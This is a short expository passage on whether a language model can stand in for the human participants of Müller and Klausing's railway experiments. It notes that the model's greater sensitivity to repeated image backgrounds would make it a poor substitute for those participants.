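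Researchers who want to simulate participants in the railway experiments could start by comparing the simulation with existing results. Müller and Klausing's participants gave the AI almost the same rating whether or not all five examples had the same background. If a language model looking at the same images gave lower ratings when the background was repeated, it would be better than those participants at noticing the flaw, but a poor substitute for them. A developer who relied on it might conclude that people would notice the flaw, although most participants did not.
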